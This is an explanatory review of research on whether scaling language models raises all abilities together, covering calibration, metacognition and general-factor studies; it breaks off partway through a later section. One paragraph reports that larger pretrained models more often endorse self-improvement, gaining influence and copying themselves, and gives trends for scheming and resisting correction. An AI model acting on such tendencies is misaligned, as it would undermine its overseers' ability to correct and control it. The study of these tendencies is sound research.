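# Does scaling language models raise all cognitive abilities together? General gains, uneven gains and self-monitoring

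## What it would mean for abilities to rise together

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on very large amounts of text. Scaling means building a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program), more text and more computing power. It raises scores on most tests, from arithmetic to law. Researchers disagree about whether it raises every ability together, and much of the disagreement concerns self-monitoring, the ability to judge the quality of one's own reasoning or answers.

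A model that answers 80 questions in 100 correctly gives one wrong answer in five, while one that answers 95 correctly gives one in twenty. The second model is better, but a reader who wants to find a wrong answer has to check about twenty answers instead of five, unless the model gives some sign of which ones are doubtful. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the research by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), gives the clinical example of a system that may need to reply "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when facts about the patient are missing, or when the question lies outside its scope, so that a clinician takes the case. A larger model with more medical knowledge should need to do this less often, but it won't necessarily do it when it still needs to.

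### What scaling changes

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next word, from its size and the amount of text in its training. The version of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) is

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and the remaining symbols are constants that researchers fit to observed models. Loss falls as *N* or *D* grows. The formula gives a single number for loss and doesn't show how much a drop in loss changes arithmetic, translation or self-monitoring individually.

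Developers also improve models in ways other than increasing size and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training. Pre-training on a mass of text produces a base model, and post-training refines it, either on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Some post-training produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question. According to the same report, since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. A newer model may therefore outperform an older one for reasons that have little to do with scaling.

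Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small model from one developer and a large model from another differ in training data, architecture and tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) as well as size. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such choices matter. They collected 92 open models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and tried to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks, first from size and token count alone and then with details of architecture and data composition as well. Including these details improved prediction on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percent in relative terms.

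On some measures, a model's developer matters much more than its size. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares models on factual questions, using a margin of correctness in percentage points. Roughly doubling the parameter count within Alibaba's Qwen family changed the margin by about 1.4 points, while switching to a smaller model from Meta's Llama family changed it by about 19. A trend fitted to these models by size would therefore mostly reflect the difference between developers.

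Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives better evidence. *Predictable Scale* (2025) defines a family as a set of models with common training methods, data processing or architecture. Differences between a family's smaller and larger models are more likely to come from scale, but the comparison is still not a controlled experiment. Developers seldom publish how much data and compute each model received, a gap that *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) acknowledges in its own within-family comparisons. The models may also not have been trained separately. The three Llama models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) share a parent model, so they may differ less than independently trained models would. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, can also give the small model abilities it would not have gained from its own size.

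### Three meanings of "balanced"

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask in *AwarenessBench* whether scaling alone yields "balanced awareness". "Balanced" can mean at least three things. It can mean that every ability rises, that all abilities rise at the same rate, or that all abilities are at the same level relative to people, so that a model as good as an average adult at mathematics is also as good as an average adult at judging its own answers. A series of models can be balanced in one of these senses and badly unbalanced in the others.

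The invented scores below, each out of 100, show how the meanings come apart.

| Ability | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Gain, small to large | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 62 | 85 | +45 | 70 |
| Reading | 50 | 67 | 80 | +30 | 75 |
| Judging its own answers | 30 | 33 | 36 | +6 | 65 |
| Average | 40 | 54 | 67 | +27 | 70 |

The score in every row rises at every step, so the series is balanced in the loosest sense. But the gains are uneven. Mathematics gains more than seven times as much as self-judgement, which contributes only 2 of the 27 points by which the average grows. Compared with people, the large model is 15 points ahead in mathematics and 29 points behind in judging its own answers. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the large model had nearly caught up with the average adult.

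The two stricter meanings can conflict. An ability that starts far below the human level has to grow faster than the rest to catch up, so the abilities of a series of models heading for human parity cannot all grow at the same rate.

Correlation can't distinguish these cases because it measures whether two scores move together, not how steeply each one moves. Across the three invented models, the mathematics and self-judgement scores correlate at more than 0.99. A general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests, can therefore coexist with very unequal gains.

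Real model series show the same pattern. *CroissantMiner* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on extracting structured descriptions of datasets from research papers. The combined score rose steadily with size, from 0.376 to 0.528. Nearly all of the gain came from long free-text fields, which rose from 0.272 to 0.484. The short, constrained fields scored 0.586, 0.577, 0.659 and 0.615 in order of model size. Both groups of fields improved from the smallest model to the largest, but the constrained fields declined in two of the three steps between. The declines may be noise, since the test used only 66 papers, but they show that whether all scores rise can depend on which sizes one compares. Extraction is also a narrow task, and the results don't bear directly on self-monitoring.

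In tests by Li and colleagues, the median model scored below the lowest-scoring human group on metacognition and self-awareness, but above the highest-scoring human group on social and situational awareness.

Rates of improvement on different tests are hard to compare, which the invented table doesn't show. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on a test of self-judgement. Scores on one test may already be near the maximum while scores on the other can still rise, or random guessing may earn 50 on one and 0 on the other. To say that one ability grew faster, a researcher first has to put both on a common scale, for instance by dividing each gain by the spread of scores among people, and the answer can change with the scale.

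### Monitoring and control

Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues observe that work on language models often uses the term loosely, for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave an older and stricter psychological account, which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as recalling a date, and the meta level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the upward flow of information that updates this model, and control is the downward flow that changes the work.

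Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control can start an action, continue it or end it. But speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring. Nelson and Narens treat the two as logically independent, even if they are not always psychologically independent in people. One of their diagrams shows a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no influence over it.

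In an experiment that Nelson and Leonesio published in 1988, college students studied a list at their own pace, under instructions to stay with each item until they were sure they would remember it. They recalled only 49 percent of the items on the test. The score alone does not show whether the students misjudged their learning (poor monitoring) or judged it well enough and stopped anyway (poor control).

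The same ambiguity arises with language models. Monitoring here is the model's estimate of whether its answer is right, and control is its use of that estimate to decide whether to revise, abstain, ask for a missing fact, or stop. A model could assign low confidence to all the answers it gets wrong and no others, yet still deliver them unchanged, which would make it spylike in Nelson and Narens's sense. Another could revise constantly without knowing which answers were wrong, correcting some and making others wrong. A test that scores only final answers would not show whether a model lacked monitoring or control.

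### Calibration and sensitivity

To measure monitoring, researchers need a confidence value for each answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish between asking the model to state its confidence in words ("I'm 70% sure") and reading the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Neither method directly shows how the model works. Nelson and Narens made a similar point about people's introspective reports. They proposed treating these reports like a telescope being tested, by establishing both what they get right and how they distort.

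A model's confidence values can be good or bad in two separate ways. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives 80% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 95% to each of its 80 right answers and 60% to each of its 20 wrong ones.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Among all the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which Chuan Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), took over from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. One sorts the *n* answers into *M* bins of equal width by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

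$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B_m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, and |*B_m*| is how many there are.

With ten bins, all of A's answers land in one. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the error is 0, a perfect result. B's answers land in two bins. The 80 right answers have accuracy 1 and confidence 0.95, a gap of 0.05. The 20 wrong answers have accuracy 0 and confidence 0.60, a gap of 0.60. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

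By this measure A is the better model, but its confidence values are useless for deciding which answers to trust. A lacks metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, item by item. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which Steyvers and Peters explain as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 1, the maximum.

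| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Confidence when right | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers | 4 on average | 20 |

B's fault is also easier to repair. A developer who had seen enough of B's past results could bring its calibration error to zero without retraining, by replacing every 95% with 100% and every 60% with 0%. This kind of adjustment can't fix A's fault, because A gives all its answers the same confidence.

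Model A is an extreme case, but the loophole it illustrates is well known. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes an image classifier shown seven cats, two dogs and a toad. If it answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence, its calibration error is 0. Pavlovic also warns that the error depends on the bins. With two wide bins instead of ten, all of model B's answers fall into the upper bin, where average confidence is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.80, so its error halves to 0.08. Actual models tend to lie somewhere between A and B. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and that its confidence exceeded its accuracy, so it was both moderately sensitive and overconfident.

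A and B are easy to compare because they have the same first-order accuracy, meaning they answer the same share of the original questions correctly. Larger models are usually more accurate than smaller ones, and that alone can change their sensitivity scores. To remove this effect, researchers measure metacognitive efficiency, which is a model's sensitivity relative to what its accuracy would allow. They often use meta-d′, a statistic from psychology.

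There are three main positions on how scaling affects language models' abilities. The first is that scaling raises a single general ability, and self-monitoring rises as part of it. The second is that scaling raises many functions at different rates, so a growing total can hide a function that stalls or declines. The third is only that self-monitoring improves as models grow, which is compatible with either of the others.

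## The case that scaling raises one general ability

People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores. Some researchers expect the same pattern in language models. On this view, a model that beats another on one test will beat it on nearly all of them, and scaling raises models on the general factor.

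In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) call one proposed mechanism for general gains the compression hypothesis, though they regard it as unconfirmed. According to the hypothesis, a model can't have memorised text it has never seen, so to predict new text well it has to learn compact regularities. The most useful of these describe the world that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality. Such an understanding should help with law, medicine and arithmetic. It is less obvious that it should help a model judge its own answers, since the training text mostly records what other people knew and got wrong.

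### One factor across hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied models the way psychologists study people who take a battery of tests. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and test results. Many were near-copies of one another, which could have inflated the correlations between test scores, so they kept only 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health.

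All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, well above the usual human figure. Two larger samples, which kept more of the near-copies, gave very similar results.

Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four narrower abilities under a general one, but it produced impossible values. A single factor alone fitted the data poorly. The 65.6 percent comes from a later model with one general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and separate links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor was still much stronger than the narrower one. The average loading (a test's correlation with a factor) was 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the narrower one.

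Ilić and Gignac suggest that the pattern is stronger in models than in people because the tests were long, half of them with 300 questions or more, and because models don't get tired. Both reduce random error, which lowers correlations. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor. Similarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, a standard human battery, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

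The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests that drew their questions from the same set of elementary mathematics problems. Two much longer tests, one on choosing a sensible continuation of a scene and the other on choosing the noun that fits a gap, correlated at 0.95. So a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two tests measure different abilities.

### How scale moves models along it

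Parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor across 577 models, so it accounted for somewhat more than a quarter of the variance in their general factor scores. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, were flat between 10 and 20 billion, and rose gradually from 30 to 80 billion. Only ten models had more than 80 billion. The narrower factor for knowledge and reading stopped rising at around 15 to 20 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac did not know how much text most of the models had trained on, so some of the flattening could be due to large models training on too little data for their size.

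Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used training compute instead, and compared models within families. Fitting a conventional scaling law requires training several models of different sizes, which few researchers can afford, and the result holds only for that way of training. About a hundred models were already public, but their developers had used compute with very different efficiency.

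Ruan and colleagues used a small set of general abilities to link compute to test scores. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three for about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

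Two equations connect the components to compute and to other tasks:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

*S_m* is the list of component scores for model *m*, and *C_m* is the model's training compute, which the researchers estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *E_m* is the model's error rate on a new task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the error rate between 0 and 1. The remaining symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data, and the subscript *f* marks those specific to one family of models.

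Only the first equation contains constants specific to each model family. Families may therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but two models with the same component scores should do equally well on the new task, whoever built them. This is one of the most precise statements of the general-ability view.

The first equation fitted well. In each of the 12 model families that Ruan and colleagues plot, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90 percent of the variation. Tenfold more compute raised the component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by 0.13 in its older OPT family. A good fit is weaker evidence in families with few models. Llama-2 has three sizes, and a straight line will usually pass close to three rising points.

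The second equation allows forecasts. Ruan and colleagues report that abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the smallest Llama-2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. If abilities grew independently, ordinary benchmark scores could not support such forecasts.

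### Stability across categories in newer models

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested newer models on 820 previously unpublished problems that experts wrote for the test. A typical problem presents a letter dated October 1955 and asks where the meeting it describes took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the right response is to doubt the letter.

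Patel and colleagues estimate each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

$$y_{ijk}=a_j(\theta_i-b_j)+\gamma_k+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here *y* is the score of model *i* on problem *j*, expressed in log-odds units, or logits. *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the problem distinguishes strong models from weak ones. *γ* corrects for the leniency of the language model that marked the answer, and *ε* is random error. If *a* is 1 and a model would score 50 percent on a problem, an increase in ability of 0.3 logits raises its score to about 57 percent, and an increase of 3 logits raises it to about 95 percent.

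The leaderboard covered 22 models, many of them at several settings, and their overall abilities spanned roughly 3 logits. When Patel and colleagues recalculated ability for one category of problem at a time, the results were typically within a few tenths of a logit of the overall figure, and the ranking mostly held. There were exceptions, such as Claude 4.6 Opus, which was unusually good at reasoning about time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was unusually good at lateral thinking. But ability varied much more between models than across categories for a single model.

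This is weaker support for one general ability than it first appears, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. They designed each problem to need several kinds of reasoning, so a model that is bad at one kind will lose marks in every category that involves it, and its scores will look similar across categories.

Their results also show that models can move along the general dimension without scaling. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 0.17 at the medium setting, a difference of about one logit with the same parameters. More computation per answer helped some categories more than others. Going from the low to the medium setting added an average of 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive problems and 0.17 on problems about following constraints.

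The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The index is convenient for tracking progress as new benchmarks replace ones that have become too easy. But it isn't independent evidence for a single ability, because the formula includes only one. Two AI models with the same index number could differ greatly on a function that none of the benchmarks measures.

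### Which tests go into the factor

The size of a general factor depends on the tests that researchers choose to include, and some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that there are *k* tests and that every pair correlates at *r*. If each test has a variance of 1, the total is *k*. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its variance is the sum of any one row of the correlation table, which contains a single 1 (the test with itself) and *k* − 1 entries of *r*. Its share of the total is

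$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.72, the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.72)/10, or 75 percent, of their variance. Now add two tests that have no correlation with the ten or with each other. The first component's variance is still 7.48, but the total is now 12, so its share falls to 62 percent. The component carries no information about the two new tests, so a model could rise from the bottom of its scale to the top without improving on either. Yet most readers would take 62 percent as good evidence of a general factor. Adding five such tests instead of two would bring the share just below half.

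A study with almost the same numbers exists. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found one factor with 75 percent of the variance, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. (They used factor analysis, which leaves out the variance peculiar to each test, so their figure isn't exactly comparable with a first component.) They took the result as a sign that the ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and added three tests that psychologists use on people, adapted for models:

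- Raven's matrices, which show a grid of patterns with one missing and ask which option completes it.
- A spatial working memory test, in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid opening the same box twice for no reason.
- The Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the model has to infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.

Ten models took these tests, in text and image versions. Their overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if models have a general ability. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices, which were part of the overall score, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, even though Raven's is a classic measure of general reasoning in people.

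The 0.09 correlation is imprecise because it comes from only ten models. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. The image version also requires a model to see the patterns correctly before it can reason about them, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that some models described features that weren't in the picture. On the spatial test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description of what the image already showed. A supporter of the general-ability view can reasonably argue that the odd result reflects poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

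That reply means accepting that at least one function can lag behind the rest. People show the opposite pattern on Raven's matrices, averaging about 81 percent on the images and, in a small pilot, around 44 percent on the text items. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was near zero or negative.

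The analysis by Ruan and colleagues contains a similar case. Their first component gives a weight of 0.55 to grade-school mathematics and 0.45 to general knowledge, but only 0.08 to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The low weight may mean only that the models' scores on that test were close together. Either way, TruthfulQA has very little effect on a model's score on the first component, and adding many more models would not change that if the balance of tests stayed the same. The number of factors is also unsettled. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, needed three for a sample of 29 models.

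### Size, training data and the factor

Even if every test correlates with every other, the common cause may not be an ability. Height and vocabulary, for example, correlate in children because both increase with age. In language models, the obvious counterpart to age is size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, that the dominant factors in earlier studies largely reflect model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

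Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance explained by all the factors. Scores on this factor rose with model size.

To remove the influence of size, he then fitted a curve for each task that predicts the score from the number of parameters, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. If the general factor only reflected size, the correlations should have fallen to about zero, but on average they fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest component of the correlation table fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19, or from 62 percent to 49 percent. A general factor has roughly the same 49 percent share in people.

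Kearns's forecasts support the same conclusion. He left out one task at a time and tried to predict the strongest models' results on it. The average squared error was 3.56 when he used model size alone, but 1.47 when he used component scores from the other tasks, as in the method of Ruan and colleagues. A model's results on other tasks evidently contain a good deal of information that its size doesn't.

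Kearns's own model, which lets size influence several latent abilities, reduced the error from 1.47 to 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The model did split the dominant factor into factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the explained variance. His transformation of the scores seems to have caused this split, although he presents it as a benefit of separating size from ability. When he kept the transformation but left size out, the factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent, so accounting for size made almost no difference. He also allowed the factors to correlate, so a more general dimension could still lie behind them.

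A second reply from supporters of the general-ability view is that the objection is partly compatible with their claim that scaling raises abilities together. If the common factor were nothing but scale, the claim would still be true of every test with a high loading, whether or not anything inside the model deserves to be called general intelligence. The objection more seriously weakens the inference that a model with a high score on the factor will be competent at something nobody has tested. That inference would be justified if the model applied a single ability to every problem, but not if it had a collection of separate skills that all happened to improve with size.

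Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for parameter count doesn't remove any effect of more or better text, and developers who prepare their models well for one popular benchmark may prepare them for others too. Many open models are also modified copies of a few original models. Ilić and Gignac removed most of these copies, whereas Kearns removed only models with incomplete results. Patel and colleagues provide the best evidence against the suspicion that models simply trained on the tests, because they kept all their problems private until they had finished, but their work doesn't rule out broader similarities in training.

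Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure that it reflects intelligence, meaning the capacity to solve new problems. It might instead reflect achievement, like that of a student who has studied every subject hard.

### Whether the view makes predictions

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the interesting form of the scaling hypothesis can't be tested. They distinguish a weak version, that a model's loss falls with compute along a particular kind of curve, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. An experiment could refute the weak version, for instance if the loss stopped falling, but nobody would care much about loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong version doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so no result could count against it. If a larger model fails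 to show an ability, a defender can always expect it from the next one.

Supporters of this view add that some of the surprising results may come from how the tests are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a sudden jump in arithmetic disappeared when they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

Observational scaling laws are a fair answer to much of this. Researchers can use them to forecast a level of performance on a specific task, and the forecast can turn out to be wrong. The laws also treat sudden emergence as a smooth curve that researchers had measured at too few points, so someone who believes in general ability doesn't have to claim that new abilities are unpredictable. But they cover only tasks on which at least some models have already been tested, because researchers need those results to fit β, the constant that links general ability to a task.

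The two equations also allow β to be zero, in which case a function would stay flat as models grew. The claim that scaling raises all abilities together is stronger, and it can be wrong, because it requires β to point in the direction of improvement for every cognitive function, including those that no battery yet tests.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also question the tests themselves. Tests of theory of mind (the understanding of what others believe and want) correlate well in apes and people, which evolution can explain, since both have had to cooperate and compete with their own kind. Language models have no such history, so the same tests may not correlate in them. This is a reason not to take a model's score on a human IQ test at face value. The objection is weaker against Ilić and Gignac, who measured the correlations in models directly, but a label such as "fluid reasoning" may still not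 describe what a test measures in a model.

### Tests that would decide it

Researchers would learn little from more benchmarks in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, since these would almost certainly load on the general factor. Tests on which a model could plausibly fail to improve as it grows would be more informative. Candidates include tests of spatial ability, memory and self-monitoring. Ilić and Gignac note that they did not assess self-awareness, and none of Kearns's 19 tasks or Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks requires a model to judge whether its own answer is right.

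A suitable test of monitoring would measure metacognitive efficiency, which corrects sensitivity for accuracy. Uncorrected sensitivity might correlate with the general factor only because accuracy does. The researchers should calculate the factor from the old tests alone and then correlate the new scores with it, so that the new scores don't influence the factor they are compared with.

They would need far more than ten models. With a hundred independent models, a true correlation of zero would usually produce an observed value between −0.2 and 0.2. With ten, the range is about −0.6 to 0.6. The scores would also have to be repeatable. A test's reliability is the correlation between it and a second, equivalent version of itself. A test with a reliability of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 with anything, however closely the underlying abilities are related. In one condition of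 the spatial test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so low reliability is a real risk.

If the new test met these conditions, the general-ability view would extend to self-monitoring if scores correlated highly with the factor, both across models from many developers and across the different sizes within each family. A correlation near zero would mean that the factor still covers mathematics, reading and knowledge, but not self-monitoring. Researchers would have to report the size of the gain as well as the correlation, because the correlation can be high even when the gain is very small.

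## The case that scaling raises some functions more than others

On the second view, scaling should improve whatever lowers a model's loss on its training text, and post-training should improve whatever earns rewards, while other functions may improve slowly or not at all. Proponents can accept that scores on standard benchmarks all correlate, because they think these benchmarks mostly test the abilities that training exercises most. On this account, the average score can rise smoothly regardless of how other functions change.

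Self-monitoring may plausibly lag behind other functions as models scale, because the doubts in training text are the writers' own. When a historian writes that a date is uncertain, a model can learn something about the date, but not whether it will get dates right itself. A model that imitated such text perfectly would express doubt where people do, which may not be where it makes mistakes.

An important exception is the confidence expressed in a model's probabilities, if not in its statements. Next-word training exercises this confidence by penalising the model for giving high probability to a wrong word. If functions improve with exercise, a model's probabilities should predict its errors better than its statements about them do.

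Many standard benchmarks leave some abilities untested. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by the abilities needed to answer them. Most of the benchmarks required no understanding of other people's minds and no spatial reasoning.

### How the gap between two tests changes with compute

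A relative scaling law describes how far apart two tests are as compute grows. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, start from the usual assumption that the error on any one test falls as a power of compute. They then divide one test's error by the other's:

$$E(F)=\alpha F^{-\beta}\qquad\qquad G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{other}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

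*F* is compute, *α* sets the initial level of error, and *β* is the rate of improvement. In the second equation, *γ* is the initial gap between the tests and Δ*β* is the baseline's *β* minus the other test's. If Δ*β* is negative, the other test improves faster than the baseline and catches up. If it is positive, the gap widens, even though error falls on both tests.

Suppose a small model gets 40 percent of the questions wrong on each of two tests. A model with a hundred times the compute gets 10 percent wrong on the first and 32 percent on the second. Both scores have improved, but the ratio of the second error rate to the first has gone from 1 to 3.2, which makes Δ*β* about 0.25.

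Comparing two errors by their ratio instead of their difference can change the conclusion. If one error falls from 40 to 10 percent and the other from 20 to 4, the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 6, while the ratio grows from 2 to 2.5. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because small differences in loss can mean large differences in what a big model can do.

They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ floating-point operations (the basic unit of compute) per model. At each level of compute they trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text to keep the compute equal. They then fitted the scaling laws to the best combinations of model size and amount of text. This design avoids most of the problems of comparing public models, because the architecture is the same and the training data are known. But the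 models are small. The highest level of compute is about enough to train a model of one billion parameters on 17 billion tokens.

The first comparison used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with science and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The table shows how far, in percent, each of the other subject groups trailed STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
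|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text, much of it academic or legal) | 29 → under 5 | 16 → under 5 | 19 → under 5 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21 → 12 | 8 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic rephrasings) | 21 → 4 | 9 → 0 | 8 → 0 |

Every gap narrowed. In the Nemotron-CC models, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 on the humanities, so the ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03. This is good evidence for the general-ability view, at least within academic knowledge. It also shows why extrapolating such curves beyond the data is unsafe. Extending a power law through each subject's two points would put the humanities ahead of STEM at about twice the largest budget, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this would happen.

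Results for varieties of English were less even. Held and colleagues measured the loss on written English from ten places, and it fell with compute for all ten. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percent relative to American English, and Singaporean English hardly moved. Nigerian English fell behind American English by 0.3 to 0.8 percent and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9 percent. These rates correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each place when researchers collected the samples. We would expect this if scaling helps most with the kinds of text that are most common in the training data. The effects are small, though, and predicting Nigerian English is hardly a separate cognitive function from predicting Canadian English.

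Adding parameters also had a different effect from adding data. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties changed much as they had when compute increased. Performance on all the varieties improved in parallel when they trained a model of fixed size on more text. Two models with equal compute could therefore have different profiles, depending on how their developers divided it between parameters and data.

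The third comparison is the closest to self-directed functions, although it measures a tendency rather than an ability. Held and colleagues used 154 sets of statements and questions that Anthropic's researchers had generated with a language model, and recorded the probability that each model gave to the risky response. With more compute, models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. Endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed flat or fell. In the Nemotron-CC models, endorsement of resisting correction fell by 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, while endorsement of scheming rose by 0.02. So a model's answers about its own conduct need not all change in the same direction with scale. The comparison covered only pre-training, and later training could change any of these trends.

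### Thirteen tasks from psychology

Psychologists' tasks make more varied demands than tests of academic subjects or varieties of English, which both depend heavily on knowledge of text. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 such tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. The tasks covered working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, reasoning about other minds, and metacognition. For each task, they compared the models with people in an earlier published study.

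In the n-back task, for instance, a model receives a series of letters and indicates whether the latest one matches the letter two or three places back. In the Stroop task, it must name a colour label and ignore a conflicting colour word.

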